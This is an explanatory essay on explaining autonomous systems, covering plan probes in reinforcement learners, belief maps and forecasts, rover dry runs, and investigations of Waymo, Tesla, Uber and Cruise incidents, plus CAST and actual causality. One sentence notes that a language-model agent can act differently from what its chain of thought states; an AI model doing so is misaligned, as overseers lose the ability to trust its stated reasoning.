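A network can contain a plan even if nobody programmed it to make one. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and can't pull them. The network had learned from rewards alone, without an explicit model of the game. The paper trains simple classifiers, called probes, to read the network's internal numbers and predict, for each square, whether the player will later push a box off it and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes that saw only the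 board, so the network itself must have computed much of the answer. The predicted pushes mostly joined up into paths from boxes to targets. In one example, the network started with a short route that turned out to be blocked and then switched to a longer one.

The network might have contained these plans without using them. Bush and colleagues tested this by changing the internal numbers to represent a different plan, and found that they could steer the player's moves. This makes the decoded plan a much better explanation than a saliency map, though the plans often had gaps, such as a missing push.

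Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how much such records help with prediction. They trained a separate network to predict an agent's next five moves in Sokoban and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. One of the agents was MuZero, a program that searches through imagined moves before it acts. Given only the board and MuZero's current move, the predictor was right 40% of the time. When it also received the line of play that MuZero had explored most, it was right 87% of the time. For networks without an explicit planner, giving the predictor their internal numbers improved its accuracy only moderately.

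Chung and colleagues also tried simulating the agents in a learned model of the game. A poor model harmed predictions of moves more when they came from simulation than when they came from MuZero's own plans. They doubt that simulation would suit a car that drives by camera, because the model would have to generate future camera images.

### What a reinforcement learner expects

Many reinforcement learners compute only a value for each action, not a plan that a person could read. Suppose a delivery robot earns 20 points for a delivery, loses 1 point per move, and gives turning left a value of 14. That value could mean a certain delivery after six moves (20 − 6) or a four-move shortcut that fails one time in ten (0.9 × 20 − 4). Anyone deciding whether to let the robot go would want to know which, but can't tell from the value alone.

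Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, prove that the value can't settle this. In their example, two routes both end in a reward of 2, so the value at the start is 2 whichever route the learner expects to take. Their solution is to record the expectations during training. Q-learning, a standard method, adjusts a table of values after every move:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

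Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new state and *a*′ is the best action there. The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment, and the discount factor γ can make later rewards count for less. Yau and colleagues add a belief map *H*(*s*, *a*), which holds the number of times the learner expects to visit each state and take each action after taking action *a* in state *s*, with the same discount for later visits. It receives the same adjustment, with a count in place of the reward:

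*H*(*s*, *a*) ← *H*(*s*, *a*) + α[**1** + γ*H*(*s*′, *a*′) − *H*(*s*, *a*)]

The **1** stands for a map with a 1 at the current state and action and 0 everywhere else. Both tables start at zero and go through the same adjustments, so multiplying each expected number of visits by its reward and adding the results always gives *Q*, provided that the same action in the same state always earns the same reward. If the delivery robot's map contained one delivery and six moves, the sum would be 14. The map is an exact breakdown of the *Q* value the controller uses to choose its action, including any errors in that value.

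In a blackjack experiment, an agent trained on a small, fixed set of games stopped too early instead of taking another card. Its belief map showed that it overestimated its chance of going bust. Simulating future games would not have revealed this, because the cards don't depend on the agent's beliefs. Similarly, if the van overestimated the danger of swerving, its belief map would show which collisions it expected.

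Belief maps get large quickly. A simple taxi game with 500 states and 6 actions has 3,000 values, but a full belief map for it has 9 million entries. The guarantee holds only when the values are stored in a table. Neural networks start from random numbers instead of zeros, so their maps are approximations. Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong map could lead people to attribute to the agent an intention it never had, and to hold the wrong party accountable.

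The proof only rules out working back from a value to the expectations behind it. A finished policy can still be used to forecast what will happen, though the forecast may differ from what the learner came to expect in training. Later work has described both the policy's likely results and the learner's expectations.

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) splits an agent's estimate of future reward by when each reward is expected. In one example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount of 5% per step, the two routes have similar values, 3.26 and 3.52 respectively. The split shows a single reward at the end of the upper route and a series of small, earlier ones on the lower route. The network outputs these parts directly and the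 agent chooses by their sum, so the explanation comes from the numbers that decide the action. Towers and colleagues retrained existing Atari agents to output these parts with little loss of performance.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate program to forecast the probability of chosen events at each future step, without changing the policy. In its example, a taxi uses one unit of fuel per move and has a 10% chance of getting stuck on each move. With 10 units of fuel, it will probably pick up its passenger at step 4 or 5 and drop them off at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it will probably refuel first and not pick anyone up until about step 18. An operator can use the forecast to see what the taxi is likely to do, even though the taxi doesn't store a plan.

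In another state, the taxi moved south despite roughly even odds of running out of fuel at step 6. Moving east to refuel first would have cost more and carried a comparable overall risk. An operator who saw this before departure might well have cancelled the trip.

Because the game was so small, the researchers could calculate the exact probabilities, and the forecasts were very close to them on average. For the probability of running out of fuel, though, the largest error averaged 0.17 over ten training runs for actions the policy chose and 0.34 for actions it rejected. The errors for rejected actions matter because answering "Why south and not east?" requires forecasts for both actions.

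*TalkToAgent* (2025), which uses language models to explain reinforcement learners, runs a simulator forward and reports the most likely course of events, without training a forecaster. This requires a simulator. It also leaves out everything else that could happen, an objection Ruggeri and colleagues make to an earlier version of the idea. An explanation of the delivery robot's shortcut would therefore omit the failure.

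A controller may expect an outcome without intending it. When the van brakes for a person, it may expect both to spare the person and to throw its parcels around. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) counts an outcome as intended if another action, guaranteed to have the same outcome, would have been just as good for the agent. If driving on were guaranteed to leave the person unhurt, the van would have no reason to brake, so it intended to spare the person. A guarantee that driving on would also throw the parcels around would not make driving on any better, so the damage was a side effect. Belief maps and forecasts contain both kinds of outcome, and side effects may matter just as much to someone deciding whether to let the van proceed.

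### Explaining a refusal

A rover's trace contains nothing about a waypoint it has never considered going to. Luckcuck and colleagues, who designed the nuclear-store rover, propose a dry run, in which the rover goes through its reasoning without moving. For example, an inspector might ask why the rover can't go to waypoint X, which is too close to a drum of waste.

1. The Explainer sends the instruction "go to waypoint X" to the BDI agent.
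2. The agent looks for a plan that would carry out the instruction and evaluates its conditions.
3. The plan fails because the map shows X closer to a drum than the safety distance allows.
4. The Explainer reports the condition that failed, namely the safety distance.

This requires changes to the agent. The Explainer has to identify the plan that matches the instruction and trigger the reasoning on demand.

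Before anyone connects the software to a robot, an inspector could do dry runs in a simulated store, ordering the rover to break each safety rule in turn and reading its reasons for refusing. The reasons help the inspector catch problems that a pass-or-fail test would miss. For example, a rover that refuses to go to X because its battery is low would pass the test, but may go there after recharging. The inspector could also move the simulated drum away a little at a time and check that the refusal ends at the right distance.

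One dry run covers one situation. For agents written in Gwendolen, a program called a model checker can go through every possible execution of the agent's code and check that a rule always holds, although it too relies on a description of the surroundings. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest translating the checked rules into ordinary language so that inspectors can confirm they are the right ones. (Whether any acceptable plan exists is a different question and requires its own proof.)

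All these checks cover only what the agent will choose. The rover may still choose a waypoint too close to a drum if someone has moved the drum since the last map update, and its wheels may slip towards a drum it meant to avoid.

### A question before driving on

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in it stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, sent a person a question about the bus, received the wrong answer and drove past. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes the incident.

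At about 7:55 a.m., the bus was picking up pupils on a five-lane street with no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. The Waymo car came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo car sent a prompt to the company's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car passed the bus, a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Nobody crashed. The report does not yet give a probable cause.

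The prompt disclosed the belief on which the car's next action apparently depended, which is more than many controllers disclose. It also came while the car was stopped and someone could still have kept it there. But it didn't state the intended action. "I will drive past this bus if you answer no" would have told the agent what that answer would lead to. The preliminary report doesn't describe what the agent could see, how long the reply took or what the car's own software had determined about the bus, so nobody can tell from it whether better wording would have helped.

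Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that remote agents answer requests from cars and don't monitor them continuously. About 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. An agent therefore starts out knowing little about the situation beyond what arrives with the request. Waymo also says that the car can reject the agent's advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a survey of seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that the Austin case casts doubt on such assurances. It also asks whether a slow connection or an agent without a US driving licence played a part. Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its US centres. That delay seems unlikely to matter for a stationary car, but the median doesn't rule out a bad connection on a particular morning.

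Waiting behind a bus unnecessarily would delay a car by perhaps a minute, but wrongly passing it could kill a child. It would make sense to require much stronger evidence for driving on than for waiting, and so not to rely on a single "No", especially if the car's sensors still detected flashing lights.

Waymo finished a software fix for improperly passing school buses on 17 November 2025, almost two months before the incident. Five human drivers passed the same bus, and in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, the company says it is confident that it does better than human drivers around school buses and that none of the events caused a collision. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator,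 opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that, according to the regulator's filing, most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was finished. The query will assess whether the fix was adequate.

### Time, changes of plan and human readers

The Austin car was standing still, but a car moving at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) travels 30 metres while a person takes two seconds to read an explanation, before they react to it. The delivery van that braked for a person had 1.8 seconds before a collision, so a two-second explanation would have ended after the impact. Communication adds to the delay. May Mobility, one of the companies in the Markey survey, gave a worst-case figure of 500 milliseconds, or another 7.5 metres at 15 metres per second.

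Luckcuck and colleagues suggest shorter explanations in emergencies, but this helps only if there is time for one. Otherwise, people have to approve the rule in advance, for instance after dry runs, and let the controller act on it. A controller can also take a safe action first and ask afterwards, as the Waymo car did when it stopped. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars typically pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. This assumes that the car can find a safe place to stop without help.

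A controller's plan may change over time. MuZero searches again before every move and may abandon the line of play it explored most. The taxi with 10 units of fuel usually doesn't refuel, but it heads for the gas station if it gets stuck early. Ruggeri and colleagues' forecast includes a small probability of refuelling, which the statement "I will pick up the passenger next" would leave out.

A controller's action may also differ from its stated intention even if nothing has changed. A screen can show the main controller's trajectory while a separate emergency brake is about to override it. A decoded plan may lack a step. A language-model agent can act differently from what it wrote in its chain of thought.

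A controller can sometimes show what it intends to do without announcing it. For example, a van that slows down early shows a pedestrian that it is going to stop. *The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) treats such behaviour and explicit explanation as two means to the same end, with explanation used when the behaviour alone would be misunderstood. To choose between them, the controller has to estimate how the observer currently interprets its behaviour, and this estimate can also be wrong.

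There is little evidence on whether announced intentions help people. Chung and colleagues' increase from 40% to 87% was for a trained network with access to MuZero's search, so a person looking at the same plan might do better or worse. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured whether people who hear a robot's or vehicle's intention predict its actions better or stop it sooner. Luckcuck and colleagues cite two older studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that mentioned the goal of an action, but this preference doesn't show that such explanations help people stop a machine in time.

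## Why does an explanation matter after a harmful failure?

The safety argument for explaining a harmful failure is mostly about other machines. An explanation comes too late for the person who was hurt, but other machines usually run the same software and will keep behaving the same way until someone changes it. The argument has five steps, and skipping any of them causes problems.

1. Correct false accounts of the event. Drivers and companies often give their versions within days. If nobody checks them, engineers may spend months repairing a part that worked.
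2. Locate the fault. It may lie in perception (what the controller detected), prediction (what it expected others to do), the choice of action, the execution of that action, or something a person did. Better brakes are no use to a car whose software doesn't try to brake.
3. Find out how many other machines and situations share the fault. Otherwise the company may fix one car or one junction and leave the rest of the fleet as it was.
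4. Test that a repair removes the fault. An untested repair can be worse than none, because people stop watching for a failure they believe is gone.
5. Decide whether the machines may operate again, and within what limits. Without a proper decision, a dangerous fleet may stay on the road, or a safe one may stay parked because nobody can show that it is safe.

### Katy: correcting the driver's account

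On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph, crashed into a house and killed Martha Avila, who was 76. The news agency AP reports that the driver told police the car's self-driving software was on. This software steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver remains responsible for the car.

Four days later, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy gave a different account on the social network X, quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He said the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was doing 73 mph during the crash, and the pedal was still down afterwards. In July, the NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirmed the main point. Data recovered from the car indicated that the driver had engaged the software and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator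 to 100%. The street had a 30 mph limit and ended at a junction where drivers had to turn right, but the car went straight on.

The driver's statement was therefore true, but it left out the most important fact. If investigators had accepted it, they might have looked for a fault in how the software controls speed. That could have distracted from a separate problem that, according to AP, the road-safety regulator NHTSA was already investigating. The software had failed to alert drivers to take over in fog and other poor visibility. The investigation could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars.

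Treating Tesla's account as settled would be just as premature. AP took the pedal data to suggest that the software was not to blame. The NTSB did not go that far, and in July it was still investigating every aspect of the crash. The position of the pedal doesn't explain why the driver pressed it. He might have mistaken it for the brake, misunderstood what the software would still do while he pressed it, or reacted to something the car did. Each possibility would call for a different fix, and the preliminary report doesn't favor any of them. The local outlet Covering Katy describes the findings as independent corroboration of Tesla's account, but the findings and the account both appear to rest on data from the same car. Video confirms the car's speed and path, but not what the driver's foot was doing. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter on 1 July, two weeks before the preliminary report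 came out.

### Tempe: from a label to a late brake

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, so the sensors had not missed her in the dark, as the hour of the crash might suggest.

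To find out what happened in those 5.6 seconds, investigators had Uber play back the recorded sensor data. They built a timeline, which also appears in NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
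| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The wrong labels were harmful mainly because of how the software predicted movement. It combined an object's previous positions with a typical goal for objects of that type, such as following the lane. Whenever the label changed, it stopped using the previous positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no history, and usually predicted that she would stay still. If a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or a bicycle would. Uber also hadn't included crossing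 outside a crosswalk among a pedestrian's possible goals.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required braking harder than the software's limit of 7 m/s². Uber had programmed the car to hold back emergency braking for one second in such cases, because false alarms could otherwise make it brake violently when there was no need. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car didn't alert her when it began.

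After that second had passed, the car could not avoid a collision within the braking limit, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften an impact. The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, until about one second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

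The timeline shows faults in perception, prediction, the choice of action and human supervision, but not in execution. Investigators found no defect in the brakes, and the system reported no sensor failures. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Anyone who considered only the probable cause would look for a more attentive operator and leave the software unchanged.

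The fault could also have caused harm in other cars and on other nights, because the rest of Uber's fleet of this model ran the same software. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing between junctions.

Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's previous positions when the object's label changed and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. It also let braking build up four times as fast, at 20 m/s³ instead of 5. In a simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, began braking more than 4 seconds before that moment and avoided her.

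This is good evidence that the new version would have handled that scene, although Uber ran the simulation itself. But the version contained all these changes and others, so the simulation doesn't show which were needed. Removing only the one-second delay, which press accounts of such a crash would naturally focus on, would have achieved very little. If the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds, within its old limits, a rough calculation from the recorded speeds gives an impact at about 35 mph instead of 39, because braking could build up only slowly. With the faster build-up, the figure is about 23 mph. Both estimates ignore any lag in the brakes. Avoiding the collision depended on recognising the danger earlier.

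Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. It resumed nine months later, with two operators per car, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. The company reported that removing the delay had not led to more false alarms at that speed. This supports resuming at 25 mph, but it provides little evidence about testing at 45 mph, as Uber had done in Tempe.

### San Francisco: a safety manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

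On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to analyse the car's behaviour and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine Cruise's dealings with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines details from both reports into a single timeline.

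The second movement was a safety feature. After some collisions, the car was supposed to pull over and reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the risk of another crash. The front bumper had hit her, but according to Cruise's summary of Exponent's findings, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. The software relied on its tracking of objects just before impact, but it had been losing track of her, and at such close range the car's body largely hid her from the lidar, its laser sensor. A mapping error also contributed, because the software failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

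The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second before it set off. Two seconds later, a front wheel began to spin because the trapped woman's body resisted the car's movement. The software detected the loss of grip and brought the car to a stop 8.8 seconds after impact. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The software never identified a person under the car. A side camera filmed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them.

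Cruise also failed to disclose the dragging properly. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials on 3 October. The company planned to play a 45-second video of the whole event and wait for questions. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Journalists saw a clip that ended just before the taxi hit her. Koopman notes that the written reports Cruise sent to NHTSA after one day and after ten days also left out the dragging.

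Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. The firm was working for Cruise and did not interview any of the regulators, so this finding deserves some caution.

Cruise truthfully told people that the Nissan had caused the first collision, which early media reports had wrongly blamed on the taxi. But its account left out the dragging, the one part of the accident that Cruise could repair. The company kept its fleet running, and its chief executive justified this by calling the accident an extremely rare "edge case". That description fits a pedestrian being thrown from one car into the path of another, but not the dragging, which required only that a car hit someone, misjudge where the person was and then move. How rare a failure looks depends on how people describe it, and Cruise's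 description left out the taxi's own contribution.

For the three weeks before the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, the company's taxis had been driving with the fault that caused the dragging. On 2 November, Cruise recalled 950 cars and updated their software.

### CAST: what made each action seem right?

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a method of accident analysis that would have looked for causes other than the Nissan. Her paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* argues that an accident model should go beyond blame and help engineers learn about all the factors involved, including social and organisational ones. Her method, CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), treats an accident as a failure of control and counts people, software, companies and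 regulators as controllers.

Each controller works from a process model, which is its picture of whatever it controls. A thermostat's process model consists of a temperature and whether the boiler is running. A fleet manager's includes everything the manager believes about the cars, right or wrong. *Engineering a Safer World* explains the underlying theory.

The analyst starts from the hazard and the rule that should have prevented it, such as "a car must not move while someone may be underneath". The analyst then maps who controlled what and what feedback each controller received. For each controller, the analyst asks what it did, what process model made this seem right at the time, and why that model was wrong. For software, "seemed right" means only that the program prescribed the action for the situation it had estimated. Finally, the analyst looks for problems that involve several controllers,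 such as lost messages, and recommends changes.

These questions are meant to counter hindsight bias, which makes other people's mistakes look obvious. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* lists this bias as a trap, along with "root cause seduction", the comforting belief that an accident has one root cause. People who hold this belief tend to settle on an operator's error or a technical failure, fix that symptom and then have the same accident again.

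CAST also suits accidents in which every part worked as designed. Leveson points out in the *STPA Handbook* that unsafe interactions between components can cause such accidents. The Cruise crash looks like an example, since Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. A brief CAST analysis of it might look like this.

| Controller | Its picture of the situation | What it did | Missing feedback |
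| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving software | A side impact, and an outer lane still to reach | Pulled over | A reliable view of the area beside and under the car |
| Remote assistance staff in Arizona | A pedestrian hit, and a car already pulling over | Described the crash as a minor collision | Unclear |
| Incident response team in San Francisco | A minor collision | Sent out a low-level alert and raised it almost two hours later | Word from the remote staff about the dragging |
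| Managers briefing officials | Unfair press coverage, and officials who would ask about the video | Played the video without mentioning the dragging | A check on what officials had seen |
| California DMV | By its own account, no knowledge of the dragging | Let the fleet carry on at first | A plain statement from Cruise |

A software update addresses only the first row. The remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car had already moved off by then, so Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. He also wants companies to script in advance what remote staff must tell the response team. Knowing that the software misclassified the impact is not enough to arrive at either change.

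The table also shows a weakness of the method. Investigators can look up much of the software's process model in the recorded data, but they have to reconstruct a person's from messages and memories. Nobody has explained why the crash was logged as minor when the remote staff had seen and heard so much of it, and there is no indication that Cruise spoke to them until weeks later. The method can also produce a long list of plausible contributions, but establishing which of them, if different, would have changed the outcome requires a more formal definition of a cause.

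The Katy investigation has not yet established what the driver believed the car was doing when he pressed the pedal, which would be the first question in a CAST analysis.

### When counting failures is enough

Engineers often fix a failure without understanding its cause. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots tips over 200 times a month on wet kerbs. The company lowers the speed limit for half the robots, chosen at random, and over the next month that half tips over 40 times and the other half 100. The lower limit works, and the company can adopt it without learning why the robots fall. When failures are frequent and similar, and each does little harm, it is hard to find a better method than this kind of comparison.

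Counting incidents can also cast doubt on a repair, as it did with Waymo's software fix for how its cars behave around school buses. A pattern of incidents can be enough to prompt an investigation. AP reports that NHTSA opened one into Tesla's software because of 58 incidents in which cars reportedly broke traffic laws.

Uber had no such pattern. According to the NTSB, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the fatal one. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind. The Uber car was the striking vehicle in only two, one involving a bent bollard and the other a parked car. None of the 37 involved hitting a pedestrian. An engineer working from these numbers would have tried to prevent rear-end collisions.

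The 50,000 earlier runs along the route didn't prove much either. If each run has a probability *p* of ending in a collision with a pedestrian, the chance of *n* runs without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So, at the usual 95% confidence level, 50,000 runs without such a collision show only that the risk was below about 1 in 17,000 per run. To show that a repair had brought it below 1 in 50,000 would take about 150,000 more runs without a collision, and pedestrians would bear the risk in the meantime. Even this assumes that the runs are alike and that nobody changes the software, since a new version may have new faults. When a failure is rare, severe or new, more people will be hurt before there are enough cases to judge the risk this way.

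Simulating the crash puts nobody at risk, but it tests only one scene. A car that now avoids a woman with a bicycle might still hit a man with a pram. The explanation helps engineers choose other scenes to test, namely those in which an object crosses the road while its label keeps changing.

An explanation also lets engineers measure how often the problem occurs without waiting for another crash. The software presumably changed objects' labels on many trips that ended without incident, and each time it would have ignored the object's previous positions. Engineers can search old recordings for these cases and check how often they happen before and after a repair.

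Some precautions work without a detailed explanation of the failure. Uber's second operator and 25 mph limit protect against many faults, including ones nobody has found. But broad precautions can have side effects. Cruise could have prevented the dragging by making its cars stay put after every collision, but stopped cars can block traffic. Cruise had already faced heavy criticism for stranded cars that did so, and Koopman suspects that this criticism was one reason its cars were so quick to move.

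## Which conditions caused the failure?

Actual causality is the study of what caused a particular event, as opposed to general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". It provides formal definitions of a cause, which CAST lacks. Most of these definitions build on a test that courts also use, in which A is a cause of B if B would not have happened without A.

### When either condition was enough

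This test fails when two conditions would each have been enough to cause the outcome. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes a dry forest in which an arsonist drops a lit match and lightning strikes a tree. Either alone would have burned the forest down. Removing only one would not have prevented the fire, so neither counts as a cause under the test.

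The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition for such cases in 2001 and revised it in *Causes and Explanations* (2005). An analyst first describes the event with variables and structural equations, which give the value of one variable in terms of others. For the forest, *L* is 1 if lightning strikes, *M* is 1 if the match drops and *F* is 1 if the forest burns. If either is enough for a fire, *F* = max(*L*, *M*). If the fire needs both, *F* = min(*L*, *M*). An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and recalculates everything that depends on it. Setting *M* to 0 leaves *F* at 1 under the first equation but changes it to 0 under the second.

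Halpern and Pearl proposed repeating the simple test under altered circumstances. If the lightning had not struck, the fire would have depended on the match, so the match counts as a cause. It is hard to decide which alterations to allow, and counterexamples have led to several revisions of the definition. In his 2015 version, Halpern lets the analyst hold other variables only at their actual values. The match and the lightning are then a cause together, because changing both prevents the fire, and each is only part of a cause.

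Holding variables fixed helps when either of two conditions could have caused the failure but one acted first. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it just before Billy's would have. A model that contains only the two throws has the same equation as the forest fire and doesn't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's. Halpern therefore adds variables for whose rock hit the bottle. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit, the bottle survives when Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. Holding variables fixed in this way doesn't make Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whether or not he throws. The verdict depends on which variables the analyst includes. Halpern regards this as a feature, but it also means that two investigators can agree on all the facts and still disagree about a cause.

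### Reproducing a crash and preventing it

*Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, a 2026 paper by Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues for the robotics conference ICRA, applies this theory to a simulated car. A neural network steers the car along a track with obstacles. Each obstacle is a variable with the value 1 if it is present and 0 if it has been removed. The outcome is 1 if the car has the same crash as before. The analysis treats the network as a black box and requires only rerunning the simulation.

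Two crashes count as the same if the car hits the same obstacle. Without this rule, the method might explain a different crash that happens after an obstacle is removed. Elimelech and colleagues also exclude obstacles that the car's sensor never observed, since an obstacle beyond the crash site can't have influenced the car. The method keeps the shape of the track fixed, so an explanation applies only to that track.

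Their paper covers only explanations that reproduce a failure. Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, add a second kind for preventing one:

- A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are removed, and no smaller part of the set does so.
- A necessary explanation is a set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene prevents that crash, and removing a smaller part of the set does not.

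The results for their example scene show why both are needed.

| Obstacles on the track | Same crash? |
| --- | --- |
| All | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |
| Only 1 and 3 | No |
| All except 6 | No |

The car hits obstacle 6, but the other obstacles can still matter because the car steers in response to what it observes, which changes its position or angle when it reaches obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 form a sufficient explanation. If an engineer read it and removed only obstacle 3, the car would still crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. With 5 and 6 in place, either obstacle 1 or obstacle 3 is enough to cause the crash, like the match and the lightning. Obstacles 1 and 3 together form a necessary explanation because removing both prevents the crash, but they don't cause it on an otherwise empty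 track.

The engineer can use a sufficient explanation to generate tests by keeping obstacles 3, 5 and 6, varying the rest and rerunning the car to look for more scenes with the same crash. This saves a lot of searching if crashes are rare. A necessary explanation shows what to change in the original scene to avoid the crash.

Yaacov and colleagues write that sufficient and necessary explanations can't be deduced from each other. This is true of a single explanation, but necessary explanations could be deduced from a complete list of sufficient ones, because any set of obstacles that reproduces the crash must contain a sufficient explanation. Suppose the only two sufficient explanations were obstacles 3, 5, 6 and obstacles 1, 5, 6. Removing obstacle 5 would break up both and prevent the crash. Obstacle 5 alone would then be a necessary explanation, and removing it would be an easier repair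 than removing 1 and 3. The paper doesn't report whether the scene has other sufficient explanations or what happens when only obstacle 5 is missing.

The degree of responsibility measures how much an individual obstacle matters. It is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains the obstacle, or 0 if there is none. Removing obstacle 6 alone prevents the crash, so its degree is 1. Removing obstacle 1 alone does not, but removing 1 and 3 does, so the smallest necessary explanation containing obstacle 1 has two members and its degree is 1/2. The same goes for obstacle 3. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), introduced the measure with elections. If a candidate wins 11–0, six voters have to switch sides to change the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. (It doesn't measure moral blame, which they say also depends on intentions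 and on the alternatives that were open.)

### Finding the conditions by simulation

Nineteen obstacles give 524,288 possible combinations to leave on the track, too many to simulate for every crash. Yaacov and colleagues therefore estimate each obstacle's responsibility first and use the estimates to guide the search.

1. Run the original scene and record which obstacle the car hits.
2. Run 50 variants, each with a random selection of obstacles removed.
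3. Keep the selections whose removal changed the outcome, and discard any that contain a smaller one.
4. Score each obstacle as 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining selection that includes it.
5. Remove the obstacle with the highest score, then the top two, and so on, until the original crash no longer happens.
6. Look among the removed obstacles for a smaller set that also prevents the crash.

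Poor estimates slow the search but don't make its answer wrong, as long as removing every obstacle prevents the crash. In the experiments, the obstacle that the car hit had to stay, because removing it is a trivial answer. The guarantee then holds only if the car can get past this obstacle when it is the only one on the track.

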